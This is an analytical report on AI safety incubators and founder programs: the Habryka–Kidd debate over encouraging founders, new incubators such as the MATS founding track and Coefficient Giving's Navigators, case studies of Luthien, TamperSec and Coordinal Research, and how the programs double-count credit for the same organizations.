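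Oli Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, wrote the long critical reply. He is the Oli who has advised people against starting incubators. (Kidd's example of how outside help can make a founder was a workshop that Lightcone ran in the winter of 2021–22. He thought MATS would have struggled to grow without it.) Habryka agreed that more people should start organizations, but he thought Kidd's arguments for it were weak. He wrote that the obvious examples of AI safety founders are the people who founded Anthropic and OpenAI, and he doesn't think that went well.

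His main point was that an ordinary startup with a bad idea runs out of customers, but a safety organization with one can keep going for years if funders or AI labs like it. Without that feedback from customers, its founders need their own understanding of what would reduce the risk. He predicted that if young people are encouraged to found "AI safety" organizations in general, most will end up selling labs training tasks for their models that are only vaguely connected to safety. He guessed that this makes things worse, and was fairly confident that it doesn't make them much better. He wanted founders who had shown good strategic judgment by writing in public, or who had spent a long time with a mentor who had done so.

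Kidd had argued that programs could keep standards up by selecting harder. Habryka replied that selection gets less reliable as a field grows, because more applicants learn to look like what the selectors want, and rejected applicants may campaign for lower standards. He thought this had already happened at MATS. He wrote that the typical participant had become worse over several cohorts and that half of the participants couldn't really say why AI might threaten human existence.

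Kidd answered that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings and coding scores had risen. The acceptance rate is weak evidence because, as Habryka pointed out, a flood of applicants trying to look right would also lower it. The ratings are better evidence, but mainly of research skill. Kidd agreed that more and more of his mentors care mainly about that and less about strategy, which he considers an advantage. The two men were partly describing the same change and disagreeing about whether it was good.

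Habryka's "half" was an impression. The only participant in the thread who had attended both an early and a recent cohort gave it limited support. This person thought the earlier cohort's best people were slightly more impressive, but that it also had more very incompetent people. A few people in the later cohort seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it.

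Kidd had the better numbers on founders. He knew of two companies with roots in AI safety that sold training tasks to labs, compared with about 150 organizations that promoted safety. He also estimated that about 2% of MATS alumni work on AI capabilities at the leading labs. Habryka replied that selling training tasks had only recently become lucrative, and offered to bet that there would be many more such companies within a year or two. That's a fair answer, but it turns his claim about what founders do by default into a forecast. Habryka also offered a five-year bet on how the organizations Kidd admired would turn out, with a trusted panel as judge. The panel's verdict would be better evidence than anything in the thread, but Kidd doesn't seem to have accepted either bet.

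Other commenters questioned the same weak point. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, struggled to think of a successful organization in the field without at least one highly experienced co-founder, and didn't think promoting the idea to junior people was a good way to get more good founders. When someone asked about Apollo, the reply named its chief operating officer, who had joined shortly after it began, but another commenter couldn't find any AI safety experience on his résumé. Apollo, MATS's most prominent success, may therefore be an exception to the pattern Nanda described.

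A different commenter in effect repeated the complaint Joe had made about Catalyze two years earlier. The commenter argued that founders who look for ideas by applying to incubators and circulating pitches will start a fifth company that tests AI models, because the people they ask haven't noticed the neglected problems. Kidd replied that the field had only three or four decent-sized testing organizations and could use more. He may be right about testing, but his reply doesn't address the worry that founders will miss neglected problems.

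By the end, Kidd had conceded that strong researchers should found research organizations, and he defended learning on the job mainly for training programs, advocacy and products. MATS's record fits that narrower view. Timaeus grew out of a research agenda, and its founders had gone through the kind of long apprenticeship Habryka wanted. The record is evidence that research training can produce good founders. It provides almost no evidence about people who want to build something but have no research background, because MATS admitted hardly any of them until 2026.

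### The founding track

In 2026 MATS announced a Founding & Field-Building track for the cohort that ran from September 28 to December 4, mostly in Berkeley and London. Fellows received $5,000 a month for ten weeks, plus housing, meals, travel and up to $8,000 a month for computing. Some can stay for another six to twelve months. For the next cohort, from January to April 2027, MATS raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and extended the program to twelve weeks.

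Applicants fill in a general form, which takes an hour or two, and then apply to particular mentors, who can set further tests before the final interviews. The mentors include founders, program directors and investors, and their requirements vary widely. MATS's *Founding & Field-Building* page from May 2026 describes a stream run by Halcyon, which funds and invests in new organizations. Fellows in this stream need strong technical skills or expertise and a rough idea, not a finished pitch. They get a 45-minute meeting every two weeks and complete freedom over what to build. In another stream, whose mentor offers space at BlueDot's office, fellows spend a week or two deciding what to do and the rest of the program doing it, with at least an hour of meetings a week.

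Not everyone on the track founds an organization. Halcyon also wanted experienced recruiters to search its database of thousands of people and match them with companies it backs. Eleos AI Research, which works on the welfare of AI systems, wanted generalists to run its events and help with operations. A fellow in one of these roles is closer to a new employee than to a founder, so MATS should count the two separately if it later reports how many organizations the track produced.

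Some of the entry requirements address a small part of Nanda's objection. Applicants to one stream on the current MATS page need a record of running AI safety programs or impressive experience elsewhere, such as scaling a startup as an early employee or spending five years at a top consultancy. The stream therefore isn't aimed at undergraduates, though such experience isn't the same as understanding the field. The first cohort has only just finished, and MATS doesn't appear to have published the cohort's projects.

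MATS overlaps heavily with Catalyze. Both take people before they have settled on an idea, pay them a stipend, and introduce them to experts. MATS can offer more money and a longer stay. Catalyze has its own circles of donors and investors, which gave several pilot organizations their first funding, while a MATS fellow's access to funders depends more on the mentor. Catalyze's pilot also gave participants a set period to try out co-founders, and MATS doesn't advertise anything like it. Still, the obvious next step for alumni of the research fellowship used to be Catalyze and may now be another few months at MATS.

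### Nobody else lining up

When Kidd made his grant, he wrote that he didn't see "anyone else lining up" to build an AI safety incubator. One small team was trying to incubate AI safety projects that year, without much success. In his 2025 essay, he recommended six programs to founders, including Halcyon Futures, Seldon Lab and Entrepreneur First's def/acc. Austin Chen has since launched Surplus, an incubator for software projects in effective altruism and AI safety, which he discussed with Habryka in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. Three larger organizations have also entered the field, or are about to.

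| Program | Whom it is for | Length | Money for founders | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS founding track | Individuals, with or without an idea | 10–12 weeks, possible extension | $5,000 a month, rising to $6,400 | First cohort just finished |
| Constellation's Founders Residency | Founders with a settled plan, alone or in teams | 6 months | None | Next cohort starts January 2027 |
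| Kairos Labs | Mainly founders of non-technical projects | Not announced | Not announced | Opens early 2027 |
| Navigators Incubator | Individuals or teams of up to three; security experts first | 6 months to 2 years | Previous salary, up to a cap | Recruiting its first cohort |

Constellation is a research center in Berkeley that houses more than 25 AI safety organizations. Its earlier program, the Constellation Incubator, lasted four months and welcomed people who were still looking for an idea. Its replacement, the Constellation Founders Residency, will take three to six teams that have already decided what to build. It offers them desks, a staff member to help with problems, and introductions to people in the building, but no curriculum. Constellation takes no equity and gives no money. It expects most teams to have funding already, though it can introduce the others to funders who make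 grants of $250,000 and up. Constellation says it made the change because people exploring ideas already have plenty of support, which they lacked in 2023.

Kairos, which runs training programs and supports university groups, had three employees in January 2026. Later that year it announced $50 million over two years from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The money is for all of Kairos's projects, including its incubator, Kairos Labs. Kairos knew about Catalyze, BlueDot's incubator and Halcyon, but thought that non-technical projects led by people who know the field deeply still had too little support. Kairos hasn't yet shown that it can run an incubator. In September it was advertising on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* for someone to design the program from scratch, at a salary of up to $270,000.

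Coefficient Giving is also starting an incubator, the *Navigators Incubator*, which will roughly match participants' current salaries, up to a cap, for six months to two years while they study a problem and plan how to solve it. The first cohort is for people who can secure AI systems against theft and tampering, for example by protecting the files that contain a trained model. Ideally, each participant would then launch something that could grow to $10 million or more, but Coefficient Giving would also be happy if someone started a team inside an existing organization. A place in the program doesn't guarantee a grant. Two years of salary addresses the old objection that only people without a mortgage can afford to found something, and it comes close to the two-year guarantee that Joe asked for in 2023.

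Coefficient Giving has also put out a public call for founders, described in its *Project Tailwind*, with talent scouts and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. This is roughly what Kidd's essay had asked funders to do when it called for them to openly invite people to start organizations.

Founders now have a choice of programs, but several of them share a funder. Coefficient Giving pays for Kairos and runs both Navigators and Tailwind, and under its old name it was among the donors MATS thanked in its alumni report. In the dispute over Kidd's essay, one commenter warned that founders who want to grow quickly will build what this grantmaker and the AI labs like, because nobody else could fund them. More incubators won't fix that if the same grantmaker funds or runs most of them. Catalyze's circles of smaller donors reduce this dependence slightly.

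## Three organizations that went through several programs

Luthien, TamperSec and Coordinal Research each took part in Catalyze's pilot and two other programs. Coordinal has since closed, and its founder published a long, unusually frank account of why.

### Luthien

Jai Dhyani was a machine-learning engineer at Meta and Amazon before he joined MATS in the summer of 2024. There he worked with METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do. During Catalyze's pilot he founded Luthien, which makes oversight tools for deployed AI. The idea for Luthien builds on Redwood Research's work and did not originate in either program, though his months at MATS probably helped him find it.

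Catalyze helped with most of the rest. In a testimonial, Dhyani credited the program with "the structure, information, and connections" he needed. He raised nearly $190,000 through Catalyze's donor circle, less than two-fifths of what Luthien was seeking in order to hire several software developers and a product manager in Seattle. That total may include a seed grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which Luthien mentioned when Catalyze introduced the cohort. Catalyze put a lot of effort into matching co-founders but apparently didn't supply one for Luthien, since Dhyani was still the only founder listed at the end of the program.

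In April 2026 Luthien was among the teams due to pitch at Seldon Lab's second demo day in San Francisco. The afternoon's schedule included an interview with Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator, and time with founders from the first batch. By then Luthien needed larger investors and paying customers, and Seldon could introduce it to both. Luthien doesn't appear to have published how much it has raised since or who uses its tools.

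Luthien was a non-profit in early 2025, and donors paid for its first year. It isn't clear whether it is still a non-profit. Seldon normally invests in the teams it takes, but investors can't buy shares in a non-profit. Luthien may have become a company, set one up alongside the non-profit, or joined Seldon without an investment.

### TamperSec

Jonathan Happel began working full-time on TamperSec in September 2024, the month Entrepreneur First's def/acc cohort started. TamperSec's enclosure fits around existing AI servers and deletes a secret key if someone tampers with the hardware. Without the key, the server can no longer prove that nobody has altered it. TamperSec credits def/acc, Catalyze, Impact Academy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund with supporting it, but hasn't said publicly what each contributed.

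Outsiders can judge the programs only by what they offered. Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* describes a new educational institution that trains people to work on the world's most pressing problems. At def/acc, Clifford promised to advise every team that Entrepreneur First funded. He had also recruited Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, and Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government. Both would be useful contacts for a company that hopes governments will rely on its product to check compliance with AI treaties. Entrepreneur First doesn't seem to have disclosed whether it invested.

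The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) recommended the largest known sum, $461,000 for TamperSec, with $376,000 to come from Jaan Tallinn and the rest from Blake Borgeson. The round was for hardware that could verify compliance with agreements about AI without revealing private information. It ran in the second half of 2024, and Catalyze's pilot only started in November, so Catalyze probably had little to do with the grant. TamperSec already had a founder, a product and a registered company by then. Happel was still its only founder when the pilot ended.

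The same round recommended about $3.6 million for other hardware projects, including $1.2 million for Amodo Design and $1.3 million for two projects at the company Earendil. Happel's statement that nobody else had made progress may have been true of tamper-detecting enclosures, but other teams were working on the wider problem with more money.

By early 2025 TamperSec had built two versions of its hardware and planned to have a product ready for sale that year. It was hiring two engineers and a business development lead. TamperSec said the business lead would identify likely early customers and set up pilot programs, so the company was still looking for its first buyers. It doesn't appear to have announced a customer, a finished product or another funding round since. That is only weak evidence that anything went wrong, because hardware takes a long time to develop and a security company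 may have good reasons to stay quiet.

### Coordinal Research

Ronak Mehta had a doctorate in machine learning and a year's experience at an AI startup when he joined MATS in 2024. He met his first co-founder at Catalyze, and they parted in late January 2025. Mehta then joined with Jacques Thibodeau, also a MATS alumnus, and their organizations, Lyra Research and Vectis AI, merged to form Coordinal Research. A safety researcher might ask Coordinal's system to repeat a published experiment with some change, and the system would write the code, run the experiment and return a report.

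At first Coordinal Research presented itself as a non-profit. Mehta and Thibodeau wrote on Manifund that, with money for computing, they could persuade larger grantmakers to support them within three months. They spent much of the first half of 2025 applying to funders such as Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but no application led to a grant. The $125,000 they raised was an investment on a SAFE. Mehta registered a company in a day, partly because he was tired of waiting for grant decisions.

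In September they joined 5050, an accelerator with a stream for AI safety companies, and worked on a product for overseeing AI agents that they thought would sell. They parted in October. Mehta started again with a new co-founder, Leo, in November, and that partnership ended in late January 2026. Mehta doesn't explain the splits in his postmortem of Coordinal Research, but he writes that both Thibodeau and Leo acted in good faith.

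He then made a last attempt on his own. He tested his system on RE-Bench, seven tasks that METR created to measure how well AI does machine-learning research. In a month, using about $30,000 of computing, he raised the average score, excluding outliers, from 0.55 to 1.62, where 1 matches METR's reference solution. But when he showed the app to a friend in mid-February, the friend couldn't work out how to use it.

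Mehta was burned out by then and decided to continue only if someone paid for the work. He sent Coefficient Giving a one-year, $1 million budget that included three engineers or researchers, some contractors, a half-time operations chief and $250,000 for computing. Coefficient Giving turned it down in April, citing insufficient research experience. Coordinal still exists on paper and the investor's SAFE remains in force, but Mehta has moved on to contract work.

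### What an incubator could have changed

After the pilot, Mehta credited Catalyze's mentoring, networking and co-founder matching with directly helping to found Coordinal. In the postmortem he still calls Catalyze great for working out what building an organization would involve, but he wonders whether independent funding and a loose affiliation somewhere would have been better for him than having an organization. These views are compatible, since Catalyze may have been essential to founding Coordinal even if founding it was a mistake.

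He argues that a grant too small for the work can do harm, because it keeps founders going without letting them finish anything. More than half of the $125,000 went on computing and contractors. Over six months, the rest would have paid two founders at most about $5,200 a month each, roughly what a MATS fellow now gets on top of free housing.

The argument is a little too strong for Mehta's own case. His best result cost $30,000, about a quarter of the investment, and the AI model he used came out in May 2025. He could have run those tests that summer, when the scores would have impressed people more, but he was saving money and building a platform. He says he should have done the experiments six to ten months earlier. An incubator or the investor could have pushed for that by agreeing with him on a result to show by September and a decision to make afterward. Catalyze's program had ended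 in February, just before he had money to plan with.

An incubator could also have been more careful about co-founders. Mehta now thinks that the standard advice to find a co-founder partly serves to protect funders, and that he should have ended both later partnerships sooner or worked alone from the start. But he also says that he was trying to run an organization, do the research engineering and build the cloud infrastructure, which was too much for one person. Employees might have served him better than another co-founder with an equal share.

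His first pairing is in some ways a point in Catalyze's favor, because the two worked together for a while, found that it wasn't right and stopped before there was a company to divide. Mehta and Thibodeau paired up only as the program was ending, and they later had to unwind a company that each half owned. More time to try out the partnership, or advice to wait before splitting the shares equally, might have saved them some of that work.

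Catalyze tested its matching by whether co-founders were still together after four months. Mehta and Thibodeau would both have passed in June 2025, so the test would have missed the problem. A check after a year would have been more useful.

Incubators can do much less about what investors will fund. Mehta reports that everyone in 5050's AI safety stream concluded that founders who want serious investment have to sacrifice much of their safety goal. Most of the safety companies that investors would fund were making security middleware, which is software that sits between an AI system and the programs around it. Non-profits avoid that pressure, but he thinks they have effectively one large funder to convince. An incubator could have explained this to him before he registered a company, but his options would have been no better.

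An incubator could have helped with the fundraising. Mehta regrets refusing to give funders numerical estimates of how much his work would reduce the risk from AI, and he says he refused partly out of ego. (A commenter replied that refusing was reasonable because such numbers are too arbitrary to guide decisions.) An incubator might also have paired him with a more senior researcher, which could have answered Coefficient Giving's objection.

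The hardest problem was that the AI labs were building the same tools. Anthropic's Claude Code made an early version of Mehta's system obsolete, and another of his tools, for managing several coding agents at once, is now more or less a standard feature. He concludes that the labs will build most safety tools of this kind anyway, and faster than an outsider can. No incubator could have stopped them, but a skeptical adviser might have foreseen this. The overlap between Lyra Research and Thibodeau's company already suggested that the labs would have the idea too.

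### Nine claims for three organizations

MATS can claim Luthien and Coordinal among its results, and Catalyze can claim all three organizations. Seldon Lab, Impact Academy, def/acc and 5050 can each claim one. Even if no program exaggerated, adding up their totals would give nine organizations, when the field gained three and has since lost one.

The programs' counting methods add to the overcount. MATS counts alumni who became founders, so it counts three from Luthien and Coordinal. Catalyze introduced Lyra Research and Thibodeau's company as separate organizations, so it counted four where there are now three. Adding one for each of the other programs brings the total to eleven.

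Money can also be counted twice. Catalyze reported that Coordinal had raised $110,000 from members of its circle, while Mehta gives $125,000 as the total from one main funder and a few others. These are probably mostly the same dollars, so adding the two figures would give nearly twice what Coordinal raised.

Costs, by contrast, are understated. Suppose MATS, Catalyze and Seldon each spent $50,000 on Luthien. Each could truthfully report that it had helped produce an organization for $50,000, although the total cost was $150,000. Sometimes the same donor funds several of the programs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $289,000 for MATS, $74,000 for Catalyze and $53,000 for Seldon, all from Tallinn, who was also the main donor behind TamperSec's grant.

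Lists of names would fix the count, because anyone could merge them and remove the duplicates. Dividing the credit is much harder. Suppose Luthien needed all three of its programs. Each program could correctly say that Luthien would not exist without it, and together they would claim 300% of the credit. Now suppose Dhyani attended both Catalyze and a similar program, and either would have been enough. Each would get no credit, because the other would have been sufficient, even though he needed one of them.

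Economists can divide credit in such cases using the Shapley value, which is the amount a program adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the programs could have joined. If all three were essential, each gets a third of the credit. But calculating this requires knowing what would have happened under each of the eight possible combinations of programs, including none at all, and Dhyani has experienced only one of them.

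A testimonial can't fill in the other seven. Mehta wrote that he could not imagine Coordinal without Catalyze. He might well say the same about MATS, where he spent the months before he quit his job, and both statements could be true. When a program asks a founder what it contributed, the founder naturally imagines only that program missing, with everything else unchanged, including the other programs.

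A second or third program can still be useful. Dhyani needed research experience first, then basic knowledge of how to run an organization and some initial money, and later access to bigger investors. MATS, Catalyze and Seldon offered these in turn, each at about the right time. The benefit to TamperSec is less clear, because def/acc and Catalyze's pilot probably overlapped by several weeks, and the company may have received much of the same advice twice. Another program mostly gave Coordinal another direction to consider. Mehta thinks he should have turned down more side projects, such as the workshops he and Thibodeau gave for MATS fellows.

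A funder deciding whether to renew Catalyze's grant needs to know what the next founders would do without Catalyze, not how to divide the credit for Luthien. What they would do depends on the other programs open to them, so it can change even if Catalyze's work stays the same. For example, MATS had no founding track when Dhyani finished his fellowship in 2024, but someone in his position today could apply to it.

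Catalyze's own founders had taken part in or applied to other programs. When they proposed Catalyze in 2023, Kay Kozaronek, a MATS alumnus, was in the incubation track of Impact Academy's Future Academy, and Alexandra Bos had reached roughly the top 3% of more than 1,000 applicants to Charity Entrepreneurship. MATS and Impact Academy could both reasonably list Catalyze among the organizations their participants started.
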